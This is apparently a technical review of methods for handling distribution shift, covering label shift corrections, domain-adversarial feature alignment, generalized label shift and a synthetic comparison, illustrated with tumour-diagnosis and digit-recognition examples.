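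Suppose the regional hospital's scanner makes tumours look bigger, so that 82% of malignant and 26% of benign tumours measure as large, up from 72% and 16%. If 10% of tumours are malignant, 31.6% of all tumours measure as large. Both BBSE and EM then estimate that 27.9% are malignant. The correction raises the predicted probability that a large tumour is malignant from 0.60 to 0.63, further from the true probability of 0.26. The estimated calibration error of the uncorrected model is also wrong, at 0.02 instead of 0.16.

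Earlier detection has the opposite effect. If only 50% of malignant tumours at the regional hospital are large and nothing else differs from the centre, the estimated share of malignant tumours is 6% instead of 10%.

### When sites define the classes differently

All of these methods also assume that a label means the same thing in both populations. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, examine a case in which it does not. They trained a classifier on gene activity in tumours from METABRIC, a collection that divides breast cancers into six subtypes, then applied it to two collections that use only five, TCGA-BRCA (987 patients) and GSE21653 (266 patients). The missing subtype, claudin-low, accounted for 9.5% of the training patients.

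Liu and colleagues compared the original classifier with two adjusted versions. The first removes claudin-low from the possible classes and rescales the remaining probabilities, and the second also applies the EM correction. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Like NLL, it is lowest on average when the prediction equals the posterior.

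| Collection and method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-BRCA, six subtypes | 73.8% | 0.376 | 0.035 |
| TCGA-BRCA, claudin-low removed | 79.7% | 0.291 | 0.056 |
| TCGA-BRCA, removed and EM | 80.7% | 0.275 | 0.046 |
| GSE21653, six subtypes | 63.2% | 0.492 | 0.084 |
| GSE21653, claudin-low removed | 68.4% | 0.427 | 0.036 |
| GSE21653, removed and EM | 74.1% | 0.378 | 0.060 |

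Most of the gain in accuracy on TCGA-BRCA comes from removing the impossible answer, so the gain is a poor measure of the classifier's skill. The Brier score improves at every step in both collections, but ECE does not. On TCGA-BRCA, ECE is lowest for the original classifier, even though it gave 7.6% of patients a diagnosis that is never used in that collection. The EM correction also favoured the most common subtype there, and average performance across subtypes, with each weighted equally, fell from 0.757 to 0.737.

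When EM was run without fixing the share of claudin-low at zero, it estimated that share at 7.5% in TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% in GSE21653. The correct share is zero under the five-subtype standard, which has no claudin-low label. Such tumours may still be present, but pathologists working with five subtypes have to record them under another name, often as basal-like. The inputs labelled "basal-like" then differ between collections with and without a claudin-low label, which violates label shift even if the tumours are the same.

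Liu and colleagues simulated other mismatches. Dropping the claudin-low subtype lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while dropping Luminal A, the most common subtype, lowered it by 11.3. The most damaging mismatch was a merger of two subtypes, in which the target recorded Luminal B tumours as Luminal A. Accuracy was still 79.4%, which looks acceptable, but accounting for the merger would have raised it by 12 points.

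Target predictions alone did not reliably show which classes were missing. The best of six detection rules identified the exact set in 55% of 720 simulated populations. A separate model-selection method falsely detected missing classes in 27 of 30 populations where every class was present. Liu and colleagues conclude that the list of possible labels should come from a collection's documentation.

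The study's preprocessing may cause another violation. To make different laboratory platforms comparable, the researchers replaced each gene's activity with its rank among the tumours in the same collection, so a tumour's input depends on the other tumours in that collection. Luminal A made up 36% of the training patients and 51% of TCGA-BRCA. If every Luminal A tumour had higher activity of some gene than every other tumour, the lowest Luminal A value would be at the 64th percentile in training and the 49th in TCGA-BRCA. Even if only the class proportions differed in the raw data, ranking would therefore change the inputs within classes.

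### Two necessary checks

Label shift has consequences that researchers can test. One is that the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes:

$$P_T(x)=\sum_y P_T(y)\,P_S(x\mid y).$$

Suppose 30% of malignant and 20% of benign tumours in the source are medium-sized. If 40% of target tumours are medium-sized, no mix of the two classes can produce that share, so the label shift assumption is false. The check is weak in the original example, which has only two sizes, because any share of large tumours between 16% and 72% would pass.

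Label shift also leaves the AUROC unchanged. Tasche (2025) proves that the target posterior ranks positive above negative cases in the target just as well as the source posterior does in the source, because the correction keeps the patients in the same order and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In the tumour example, both AUROCs are 0.78.

Measuring AUROC directly requires labels. Without them, analysts can calculate an implied AUROC by treating each patient as partly malignant and partly benign, in proportion to the corrected probabilities. If the inputs fit the mixture exactly, the implied AUROC always equals the source value, because the fitted mixture gives each class its source distribution of inputs. Comparing the two values then adds nothing to checking the mixture's fit. The comparison becomes informative when the target proportions come from elsewhere,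 such as a disease register, and do not fit the inputs.

A target can pass both checks even when the label shift assumption is false. In the scanner example, the shares of malignant and benign tumours that measure as large both rise by 10 percentage points. The inputs still fit a mixture, and the AUROC is still 0.78 even when calculated from true labels, but the estimated share of cancers is nearly three times the true share. A target can also pass under covariate shift, the other explanation for the hospital's 216 large tumours. In that case the true AUROC would be 0.76, but the implied value would still be 0.78.

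If the target inputs fail the mixture check, label shift is ruled out, but the posterior correction can still be right. Suppose the inputs also record which side the tumour is on, which is unrelated to the diagnosis or the tumour's size. If 50% of source tumours and 70% of target tumours are on the left, no mixture of the source classes fits the target inputs. The correction is still right because the ratio of an input's probability among malignant tumours to its probability among benign ones has not changed. Tasche calls this invariant density ratio shift.

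### Labels on a continuous scale

If the label is a number, such as age or length of stay, the weight $w(y)$ is a curve. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call estimating this curve the most challenging step, because the target data have no labels. They approximate the density of the target label at each value by averaging over a narrow window, and they improve an initial guess at the curve in stages. The method can find the right curve only if the inputs contain enough information to distinguish one label distribution from another.

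Tasche (2026) gives an example in which they don't. The source label follows a standard normal distribution, and the input takes only two values, whose probabilities depend on the label through a logistic curve. The first value occurs in 15.5% of the source and 40% of the target. Tasche ran a version of EM for continuous labels from three starting points.

| Starting distribution of the label | Rounds | Fitted share of the first input value |
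|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, spread 1 | 42 | 39.992% |
| Normal, mean 1, spread 0.8 | 52 | 39.989% |
| Normal, mean −0.5, spread 1.5 | 25 | 39.995% |

All three runs match the target inputs almost perfectly, but they produce visibly different label distributions, all of which also differ from the one that covariate shift implies. Tasche finds no obvious reason to prefer one starting point, though the source distribution is a natural choice. Close fits are expected whenever the label can take many more values than the input, so they are not evidence for any of the three label distributions.

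The reason is that the target data provide only one number, the share of positive tests, while the unknown distribution of severity is an entire curve. The problem arises even with three levels of severity. Suppose a test is positive for 10% of mild, 40% of moderate and 70% of severe cases, and 40% of target patients test positive. Every patient could be a moderate case, or half could be mild and half severe. A patient who tests positive is certain to be moderate if all patients are, but has a 0.875 probability of being severe and a 0.125 probability of being mild if the population is split. Testing more patients would not help, because an equal mixture of mild and severe cases produces the same distribution of test results as moderate cases. Lecestre's separation $\Delta$ is therefore zero.

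Choi's simulations avoid this problem by restricting the weights to a family with one parameter, $\beta$. With a similar restriction, the 40% in Tasche's example would be enough to determine the label distribution, but the answer would depend on the chosen family, which could not be tested using the target inputs.

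## Domain-invariant features and generalized label shift

The label shift assumption fails if the regional hospital's scanner makes every tumour look bigger, because the inputs within each class then change. Feature alignment is meant to remove such differences. A neural network turns each input into features $Z=g(X)$ that have the same distribution in both populations, and a classifier predicts the label from those features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

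### How DANN aligns features

DANN trains three networks together. The encoder $g$ turns an input into features, the label predictor $h$ turns the features into label probabilities, and the domain classifier $d$ estimates the probability that the features came from the target. The label loss uses only the labelled source data. The domain loss uses inputs from both populations and needs no labels, because it is known where each input came from. The objective is

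$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_{d}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[-\log h_Y(g(X))\bigr]-\lambda\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\bigl[-\log(1-d(g(X)))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\bigl[-\log d(g(X))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Training adjusts the label predictor to lower the label loss and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label loss but raise the domain loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so ordinary gradient descent can train all three networks at once.

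For a fixed encoder, the best domain classifier outputs $P_T(z)/(P_S(z)+P_T(z))$. Its loss, with logarithms to base 2, is $2-2D_{JS}$, where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so raising the domain loss brings the distributions together. The best label predictor for a fixed encoder outputs the source posterior $P_S(Y\mid Z)$, so DANN's probabilities are right in the target only if $P_T(Y\mid Z)=P_S(Y\mid Z)$.

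The method can work very well. Ganin and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per class, and used a similar set rotated by 35 degrees as the target. An ordinary network misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified every point in both sets correctly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites results for a harder shift, from plain handwritten digits (MNIST) to digits laid over random colour photographs (MNIST-M). Target accuracy was more than 55% when training on the source alone, more than 80% when unlabelled target images were added, and more than 95% when training with target labels.

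### Aligned features can match the wrong classes

Domain invariance requires sufficient features whose joint distribution with the label is the same in both populations. DANN enforces only part of this, by training the features to predict source labels and bringing $P_S(Z)$ and $P_T(Z)$ closer together. Since $P(Z,Y)=P(Z)\,P(Y\mid Z)$, equal feature distributions give equal joint distributions only if $P(Y\mid Z)$ is also the same in both populations, and DANN's objective does not measure $P_T(Y\mid Z)$.

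*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) shows how badly learning domain-invariant features can fail, even when the input is a single number $x$. In the source, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −0.5. In the target, $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every case in both populations.

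Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input, so that source features run from 0 to 1 and have positive labels above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' encoder subtracts 1 from every target input. Reflecting the target inputs instead would produce the same feature distribution.

| Feature for a target input $x$ | Distribution of target features | Positive target cases | Error in the source | Error in the target |
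|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x-1$ | even between 0 and 1 | below 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| $2-x$ | even between 0 and 1 | above 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Both encoders align the features perfectly and allow perfect source predictions, so DANN's objective has the same value for both, and more data would not help to choose between them. With the first encoder, the model is certain about every target case and always wrong. If the labels were noisy, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, the model would give the right class a probability of 0.1 nine times out of ten. Its target NLL would be 2.08, compared with 0.33 for the correct probabilities.

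The theory behind DANN allows for this failure. Ganin and colleagues start from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error that any single label predictor can achieve on the two populations. In the example, this last term is 0 for the original inputs but 1 after the misleading alignment. Training lowers the source error and the distance, but computing the last term would require target labels. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting predictions to learned features cannot lower this term and may raise it.

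Johansson and colleagues reach the same result with an encoder that treats source and target inputs alike, keeping one of two measurements, each between −1 and 1. In the source, the two measurements always have opposite signs, and in the target they always have the same sign. The label is positive when the second measurement is positive. Each measurement on its own has the same distribution in both populations, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. A model that keeps the first measurement learns to predict "positive" when that measurement is negative, so it misclassifies every target case. The second measurement is a suitable invariant feature, but no method can identify it as such from labelled source data and unlabelled target data alone.

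### When the class proportions differ

Even the best possible alignment causes errors if the classes are not equally common in the two populations. Suppose 50% of source cases and 10% of target cases are positive, and the features have identical distributions. Any classifier that uses the features must then call the same share $r$ of cases positive in both. A classifier's error rate is at least the gap between the share it calls positive and the share that is positive, so

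$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|r-0.5|+|r-0.1|\;\ge\;0.4.$$

A model that makes no errors on the source would misclassify at least 40% of the target. Calling every target case negative would misclassify only 10%. For the two kinds of ovarian tumour centre, where 26% and 10% of tumours were malignant, the source and target error rates would add up to at least 16%.

Partial alignment weakens the bound but does not remove it. If the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions is $\delta$, the shares of examples that a classifier labels positive in the two domains can differ by at most $\delta$, so its two error rates add up to at least $0.4-\delta$. Both error rates can therefore be 5% only if the feature distributions are at least 0.3 apart.

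Zhao and colleagues prove a more general-looking bound from information theory. With $d_{JS}$ the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it states that

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Bigl(d_{JS}\bigl(P_S(Y),P_T(Y)\bigr)-d_{JS}\bigl(P_S(Z),P_T(Z)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features. The proof follows the chain from true source labels to source predictions, target predictions and true target labels. The distance between the two ends cannot exceed the sum of the steps. The step between the two sets of predictions is at most the distance between the features, and each step between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.

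For proportions of 50% and 10% with identical features, this bound is about 0.07, far below the elementary bound of 0.4. It is also zero in the interval example, where the class proportions match but the errors add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest. They show that it still holds with separate source and target encoders, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes.

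The same argument applies to probabilities. Let $f(Z)$ be the predicted probability of a positive label. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, so do the predictions, and their average $m$ is the same. But a calibrated model's average prediction must equal the share of positive cases, because

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid f(Z))\bigr]=P(Y=1).$$

The average cannot be both 0.5 and 0.1, so the model is miscalibrated in at least one population. More precisely, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency satisfies

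$$\mathbb{E}\bigl|P(Y=1\mid f(Z))-f(Z)\bigr|\;\ge\;\bigl|P(Y=1)-m\bigr|$$

in each population, and the two gaps therefore add up to at least 0.4. A model that is calibrated in the source has an average gap of at least 0.4 in the target. With more classes, the same limit applies to each class separately.

Top-label ECE can be zero despite this error. Suppose the model gives half the cases in each population a 0.6 probability of being positive and the other half 0.4. In the source, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are positive, so the model is calibrated. In the target, only 20% of the first group and none of the second are positive (10% overall), so both probabilities are 0.4 too high. But the model's best guess is right for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second, an average of 60%. This matches its confidence in its best guess, which is always 0.6, so its top-label ECE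 is zero.

Applying the label shift methods to aligned features does not solve the problem, because alignment removes the evidence they rely on. Black box shift estimation compares the share of positive predictions in the two populations. If the shares are equal, it estimates no change in the class proportions. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from the source proportion of 50% and stays there, because the average prediction in the target is also 50%.

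### How much accuracy alignment costs

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), which have different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. We would expect this pattern from the bound, but matching the wrong classes could produce it even if the proportions were equal. The decline is hard to avoid in practice because finding the best time to stop training requires target labels.

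Johansson and colleagues isolated the effect of class proportions by using MNIST as the source and MNIST with more and more digits removed as the target. The source always covered the target, so ordinary training should have worked well, but DANN became steadily worse as they removed digits. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

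They then kept DANN's encoder and retrained only the label predictor, using target labels. The retrained model was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features had kept nearly all the information about the digits. Most of the error came from a label predictor that fit the source features but not the target features.

Simpler kinds of alignment have the same weakness. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* examines a method that adjusts the averages and variances inside a trained network to fit the target. In its simplest example, the input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones. The classes are equally common in the source, and a cut-off at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of cases. If seven-eighths of target cases are negative, the same cut-off still misclassifies only 2.3%.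 But the target's average is −1.5, and moving it to 0, the source average, shifts the centre of the negative cases to −0.5. The cut-off then misclassifies almost a third of the negative cases, and the overall error rises to 27%.

The experiments used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object with added noise, blur and other distortions. When the target contained all ten classes, adjusting the network raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. When it contained only one class, accuracy after the adjustment fell below 50% in the worst case. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers unadjusted kept accuracy high even then. A likely reason is that early layers respond to edges and colours, which vary little between classes, while later layers respond to the objects themselves. Alignment is thus safer for features that are only weakly related to the label, but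 the label predictor needs features that are strongly related to it.

### Covering the target, and losing information

Johansson and colleagues argue that equal feature distributions are also the wrong goal. If the target contains only cases that are common in the source, a model can learn the correct predictions for them even if the two distributions are very different. In the digits experiment, for example, a model needs no realignment to classify the 1s in a target without any 0s. Conversely, two distributions can be close by a standard measure even though part of the target lies outside the source. In two one-dimensional examples, Johansson and colleagues found a smaller distance between source and target when the source covered only part of the target than when it covered all of it.

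They propose a bound that separates coverage from lost information. For a loss $\ell$ between 0 and $M$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w(Z)\,\ell]\;+\;M\,s\;+\;\kappa.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is $P_T(z)/P_S(z)$ where the source density is above a chosen threshold and 1 elsewhere. The term $s$ measures how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where the source density is below the threshold. Both can be estimated from source data and target inputs. The term

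$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{P_T(Z)}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{P_T(Y\mid Z)}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P_S(Y\mid Z)}[\ell]\Bigr]$$

is the extra loss from a change in the posterior given the features, and estimating it requires target labels.

The earlier example of a network feature that merged sharp and blurred photographs shows why $\kappa$ matters. The feature had the same distribution in both populations, so all the weights are 1 and $s=0$. The source error is 18%, and $\kappa$ adds the other 16 points of the 34% target error.

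The model's NLL in the target is 0.71. Correcting its probabilities without changing the feature would lower this to 0.64. If the feature also distinguished sharp from blurred photographs, the NLL would fall to 0.55, the minimum for this target.

If the encoder is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features, covariate shift carries over from the inputs to the features and $\kappa=0$. But an invertible encoder cannot make the source cover a target it did not already cover. For example, MNIST contains no colour images, so the encoder must discard colour for MNIST to cover MNIST-M, but it should discard nothing that affects the label. Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a loss that favours features from which a network can reconstruct the input. They expect this to keep $\kappa$ small under suitable smoothness conditions, but they have not proved it.

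### Aligning with the right class proportions

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed generalized label shift (GLS) to deal with unequal class proportions. Since GLS fixes only the distribution of the features within each label, their overall distribution in the target depends on the label weights $w(y)$:

$$P_T(z)=\sum_y w(y)\,P_S(z,y).$$

The target features should therefore match those of a reweighted source rather than the original source. If positives make up 50% of the source and 10% of the target, the weights are 0.2 for positive source cases and 1.8 for negative ones. The reweighted source then has 10% positives, so the lower bounds on the errors no longer apply, and an encoder can align it with the target while keeping the classes apart.

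The importance-weighted domain adversarial network (IWDAN) does this by estimating the weights during training:

1. It starts with every weight equal to 1, which makes the domain loss the same as DANN's.
2. It trains the three networks for one pass through the data, multiplying each source example's domain loss by the weight of its label.
3. During that pass, it records the classifier's average predictions for each source label in a matrix $\hat C$, and its average predictions in the target in a list $\hat\mu$.
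4. It finds the weights that minimise $\lVert\hat\mu-\hat Cw\rVert^2$, subject to no weight being negative and the implied target proportions adding up to 1. This is a more stable version of the matrix inversion in black box shift estimation.
5. It averages these weights with the old ones and returns to step 2.

If the learned features satisfy GLS, the source and target error rates of any classifier based on them add up to at most twice its highest per-class error rate in the source. This is because GLS makes each class's error rate the same in both populations, and an overall error rate is an average of these, so it cannot exceed the highest. For example, if a classifier misclassifies 5% of benign and 8% of malignant source tumours, its two overall error rates add up to at most 16%. To lower the highest class error, IWDAN also weights the label loss so that every class counts equally.

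GLS guarantees that the target matches the reweighted source, but the two can also match when GLS fails. In the interval example the classes are equally common, so the correct weights are all 1, and IWDAN's objective favors the correct encoder no more than DANN's does. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a match does imply GLS if the features form a separate cluster for each label and target cases fall into the cluster of their own label. Checking this requires target labels. Their paper also bounds how far the learned features can be from GLS, but the bound includes the target error.

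Estimating the weights can also leave a wrong solution in place. If the source error is zero and the target features match the source features under some set of weights, the estimation step returns exactly those weights, whether or not they are correct. For example, if the first pass completely aligned the target features with the unweighted source, every weight would stay at 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee convergence to the true weights.

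IWDAN still had a higher average accuracy than DANN in every comparison. The table gives the average target accuracy on four standard collections: handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), VisDA (with computer-generated source images and target photographs), and two collections of everyday objects. For the lower half of the table, the researchers kept only 30% of the source examples from the first half of the classes.

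| Data | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| Office-31 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Office-Home | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| Digits, reduced source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA, reduced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31, reduced source | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
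| Office-Home, reduced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

When class proportions were unequal, DANN lost almost all of its advantage on the two datasets of everyday objects, and IWDAN restored much of it. On a further 100 digit-recognition tasks with randomly removed classes, IWDAN beat DANN every time, and its lead tended to grow with the difference in class proportions.

These accuracies are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because the researchers reported the best target accuracy at any point in training. They did this to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declined during training, but a hospital without target labels could not choose when to stop that way. The inputs in these tasks also nearly determine the labels, so suitable features were almost certain to exist.

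Even if IWDAN were highly accurate, its probabilities could be wrong because its label loss counts every class equally. The label predictor therefore learns the posterior for a population in which all classes are equally common. If a feature value is four times as common among positive cases as among negative ones, the model gives a probability of 0.8. In a target population with 10% positives, the correct probability is 0.31. The posterior correction can fix this if the features satisfy GLS and the estimated proportions are right, but it must start from equal class proportions instead of the source's.

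Dropping the equal weighting may reduce accuracy only slightly. On the digits with a reduced source, DANN reached 94.4% with true weights in the domain loss alone and 94.5% with both kinds of weighting. Without the equal weighting, DANN's probabilities would refer to the source proportions, and the usual correction would apply.

### Using several labelled sources

Labelled data from more than one population makes it easier to avoid matching the wrong classes. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for conditionally invariant components, which are features whose distribution within each label is the same in every source and in the target. With labelled data from several hospitals, a training penalty can compare the features of malignant tumours directly between hospitals, and do the same for benign ones. The target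 has no labels, so the researchers assume that features with the same within-label distribution across varied sources also keep it in the target.

This helps to avoid what Wu and colleagues call label-flipping features, whose correlation with the label has opposite signs in the source and the target. In the interval example, suppose each case also has an outline, which is irregular in 80% of positive and 20% of negative cases in both populations. Then 80% of source cases with a feature above 0.5 have irregular outlines, but with the misleading encoder, only 20% of such target cases do. The mistake can therefore be detected from the joint distribution of the feature and the outline, even though each alone has the same distribution in both populations. Wu and colleagues' method, JointDIP, uses invariant components in this way to make label flipping less likely.

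Invariant components can also expose a failed model without target labels. A classifier that uses only the outline is wrong for 20% of cases in each class, and so for 20% of the target whatever the class proportions. The flipped model disagrees with it on 80% of target cases. At most 20 points of this disagreement can be the outline classifier's fault, so the flipped model must be wrong at least 60% of the time. (It is in fact always wrong.)

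Third, Wu and colleagues use the invariant components to correct for new class proportions, which extends label shift methods to cases where other parts of the input also change.

Requiring a feature to be invariant across all sources may discard much of the information useful for prediction. Wu and colleagues note that methods based only on such features often perform about as well in the target as in the source but are rarely the most accurate. Their definition, like the original definition of GLS, does not require the features to be sufficient. In the example, the outline gives calibrated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when half the cases are positive, although the full input determines every label.

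### What GLS requires when labels are uncertain

GLS is a real restriction only when labels are uncertain, and the restriction has a simple form under factorizable joint shift (FJS). Let $\eta_S(x)$ be the list of source posterior probabilities at input $x$, and suppose there are finitely many classes, all of which occur in both populations. *Under FJS, sufficient features that satisfy GLS exist exactly when $\eta_S(X)$ has the same distribution within each label in the source and the target.*

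Let the feature be $Z=\eta_S(X)$, and suppose that its distribution within each label is the same in the source and target. $Z$ is sufficient in the source because it is the source posterior. Under FJS, the target posterior is the source posterior reweighted by the label factor $v(y)$, so it depends on $x$ only through $\eta_S(x)$. $Z$ is therefore also sufficient in the target, and GLS holds.

Suppose some sufficient features $Z=g(X)$ satisfy GLS. Sufficiency in the source means that $\eta_S(X)=r(Z)$ for some function $r$. Under GLS, $Z$ has the same distribution within each label in both populations, so $r(Z)$ does too.

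The shift may therefore change how common different inputs are, as long as those inputs give the same information about the label. In the earlier example, where more target tumours are on the left side, features that ignore the side satisfy GLS, although ordinary label shift does not hold. But if uncertain cases become more common within a diagnosis, no sufficient features can satisfy GLS.

If every input has a different source posterior, GLS is no wider than label shift. In that case $\eta_S(X)$ determines $X$, so equal distributions of $\eta_S(X)$ within each label imply equal distributions of $X$. An example is when the only input is tumour size and the risk of malignancy rises steadily with size. A feature that merged two sizes would not be sufficient, because the two sizes carry different risks. With a rich input such as an image, many inputs can share a posterior, so GLS can hold when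 label shift does not.

The tumour registry used earlier as an example of FJS shows what GLS excludes. The registry kept only a quarter of the benign records. Suppose it is the source, age is the only input, and the target population has 1,000 older and 1,000 younger women. Suppose also that half of the older women and a quarter of the younger women volunteer.

| Women | Malignant in the population | Benign in the population | Malignant in the registry | Benign in the registry | Registry posterior | Population posterior |
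|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 200 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 60 or younger | 100 | 900 | 25 | 56 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The two age groups have different posteriors, so sufficient features must distinguish between them. But 80% of the registry's patients with malignant tumours are over 60, compared with 67% in the population. GLS therefore fails, even though FJS holds and dividing the registry's odds by 4 gives the right probability for both groups.

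### Doing without learned features

Tasche argued in 2026 that if GLS holds with sufficient features, learning those features may be unnecessary. The ordinary label shift correction also gives the target posterior in this case, and it does not use the encoder $g$. Tasche therefore suggested training a model on the original inputs and using EM to estimate the target class proportions.

EM can still work when the inputs within a class have changed, because it uses the target inputs only through their source posteriors $\eta_S(X)$. Under the GLS condition on $\eta_S(X)$, these posteriors have the same distribution within each label in both populations, so they undergo an ordinary label shift. If their distributions differ enough between classes, EM recovers the correct class proportions.

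Skipping the encoder avoids the risk of matching the wrong classes and makes it easier to see where the probabilities come from, but it requires more of the source model. Under label shift, EM and the posterior correction need only full-vector calibration in the source. Under GLS, the model must predict the source posterior itself, or at least base its output on features that satisfy GLS. Calibration alone is not enough because a calibrated model may give the same output to large tumours on the left and small ones on the right. A change in the share of tumours on each side would then change the risk associated with that output.

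Tasche also assumes that the source covers the target. This is reasonable for two hospitals that record the same measurements, but not for a transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M or from computer-generated images to photographs. A model's outputs for images that never occur in the source depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Alignment was designed for transfers like these last two, and DANN achieved some of its largest gains on them.

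If FJS holds but GLS does not, EM can fail badly even with the exact source posterior and full coverage. In the registry, 80% of women with malignant tumours and 64% of those with benign ones are over 60. Only 50% of the population is over 60, so no mixture of the two classes fits. EM gets the closest fit by lowering the estimated share of malignant tumours to zero, when the true share is 15%. The corrected probability of malignancy is then zero for every woman. The mixture check would reveal this problem, but if 70% of the population were over 60, it would pass whether or not GLS held.

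## A synthetic test in which every standard assumption gives the wrong distribution

When factorizable joint shift (FJS) holds but generalized label shift (GLS) does not, methods built on the standard assumptions can give wrong probabilities no matter how much data they have. To compare the methods, He and colleagues built a small artificial dataset that meets these conditions. The task is to predict a person's health from their wealth, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The target population is all of society, and the source population is a hospital's patients, who are richer and less healthy than average.

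### The two populations

The target consists of 3,000 points spread evenly over a hexagon, with wealth on the horizontal axis and health on the vertical. The source has 125, 500, 1,000 and 1,000 points in the four quadrants. The paper's text does not specify which count belongs to which quadrant, so the arrangement below is a reconstruction. In it, the hexagon is a square without two corners, one for very poor people in excellent health and one for very rich people in terrible health. "Rich" and "healthy" mean above 0 on their respective axes.

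| Group | Source | Target | Target ÷ source | Wealth factor × health factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, healthy | 125 | 500 | 4 | 2 × 2 |
| Rich, healthy | 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 × 2 |
| Poor, unhealthy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 × ½ |
| Rich, unhealthy | 1,000 | 500 | ½ | 1 × ½ |

The ratios factorize, as FJS requires. (The importance weights are 0.875 times these ratios because the two samples differ in size, but a constant factor does not affect the posterior.) Only one other arrangement of the counts factorizes and also makes the hospital's patients both richer and less healthy than society. The arrangement in the table fits the reported scores better. A perfectly fitted source model would have a target negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.756 under this arrangement and about 0.64 under the other, and He and colleagues measured 0.765.

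In a group of 90 hospital patients with wealth close to −0.5, where 10 are healthy and 80 are not, the source probability of being healthy is 1/9. Applying the weights turns the 10 into 40 and leaves the 80 unchanged, which gives the correct target probability of 40/120 = 1/3. A method that weights by wealth alone has to multiply both groups by the same number, 120/90. This gives 13.3 healthy and 106.7 unhealthy patients, so the probability is still 1/9.

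The model must predict the mean and variance of health at each level of wealth. The best values differ between the two populations.

| | Wealth −0.5, source | Wealth −0.5, target | Wealth 0.5, source | Wealth 0.5, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being healthy | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean health | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

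A model trained on the hospital's patients therefore predicts health that is too low for society, with intervals that are too narrow. In the target, health at a given wealth is uniformly distributed, so an interval of $\sqrt3$ standard deviations on either side of the mean covers it exactly. At a wealth of −0.5, the correct interval runs from −1 to 0.5. The source model's interval runs from −1.05 to 0.21 and misses 19% of the people in the target with that wealth.

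### The results

| Assumption | Method | Target NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on target labels) | Target only | 0.600 ± 0.002 |
| No shift | Source only | 0.765 ± 0.021 |
| Covariate shift | Sample selection bias correction | 0.771 ± 0.016 |
| Label shift | Black box shift correction | 0.773 ± 0.044 |
| Domain invariance | DANN | 0.772 ± 0.021 |
| GLS | IWDAN | 0.772 ± 0.030 |
| FJS | JIADA, the proposed method | 0.626 ± 0.011 |

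The four older adaptation methods score about the same as no adaptation. JIADA closes 84% of the gap between the source-only and target-trained models. The paper does not explain what the ± figures measure or how many runs they come from, but JIADA's lead is several times larger than any of them.

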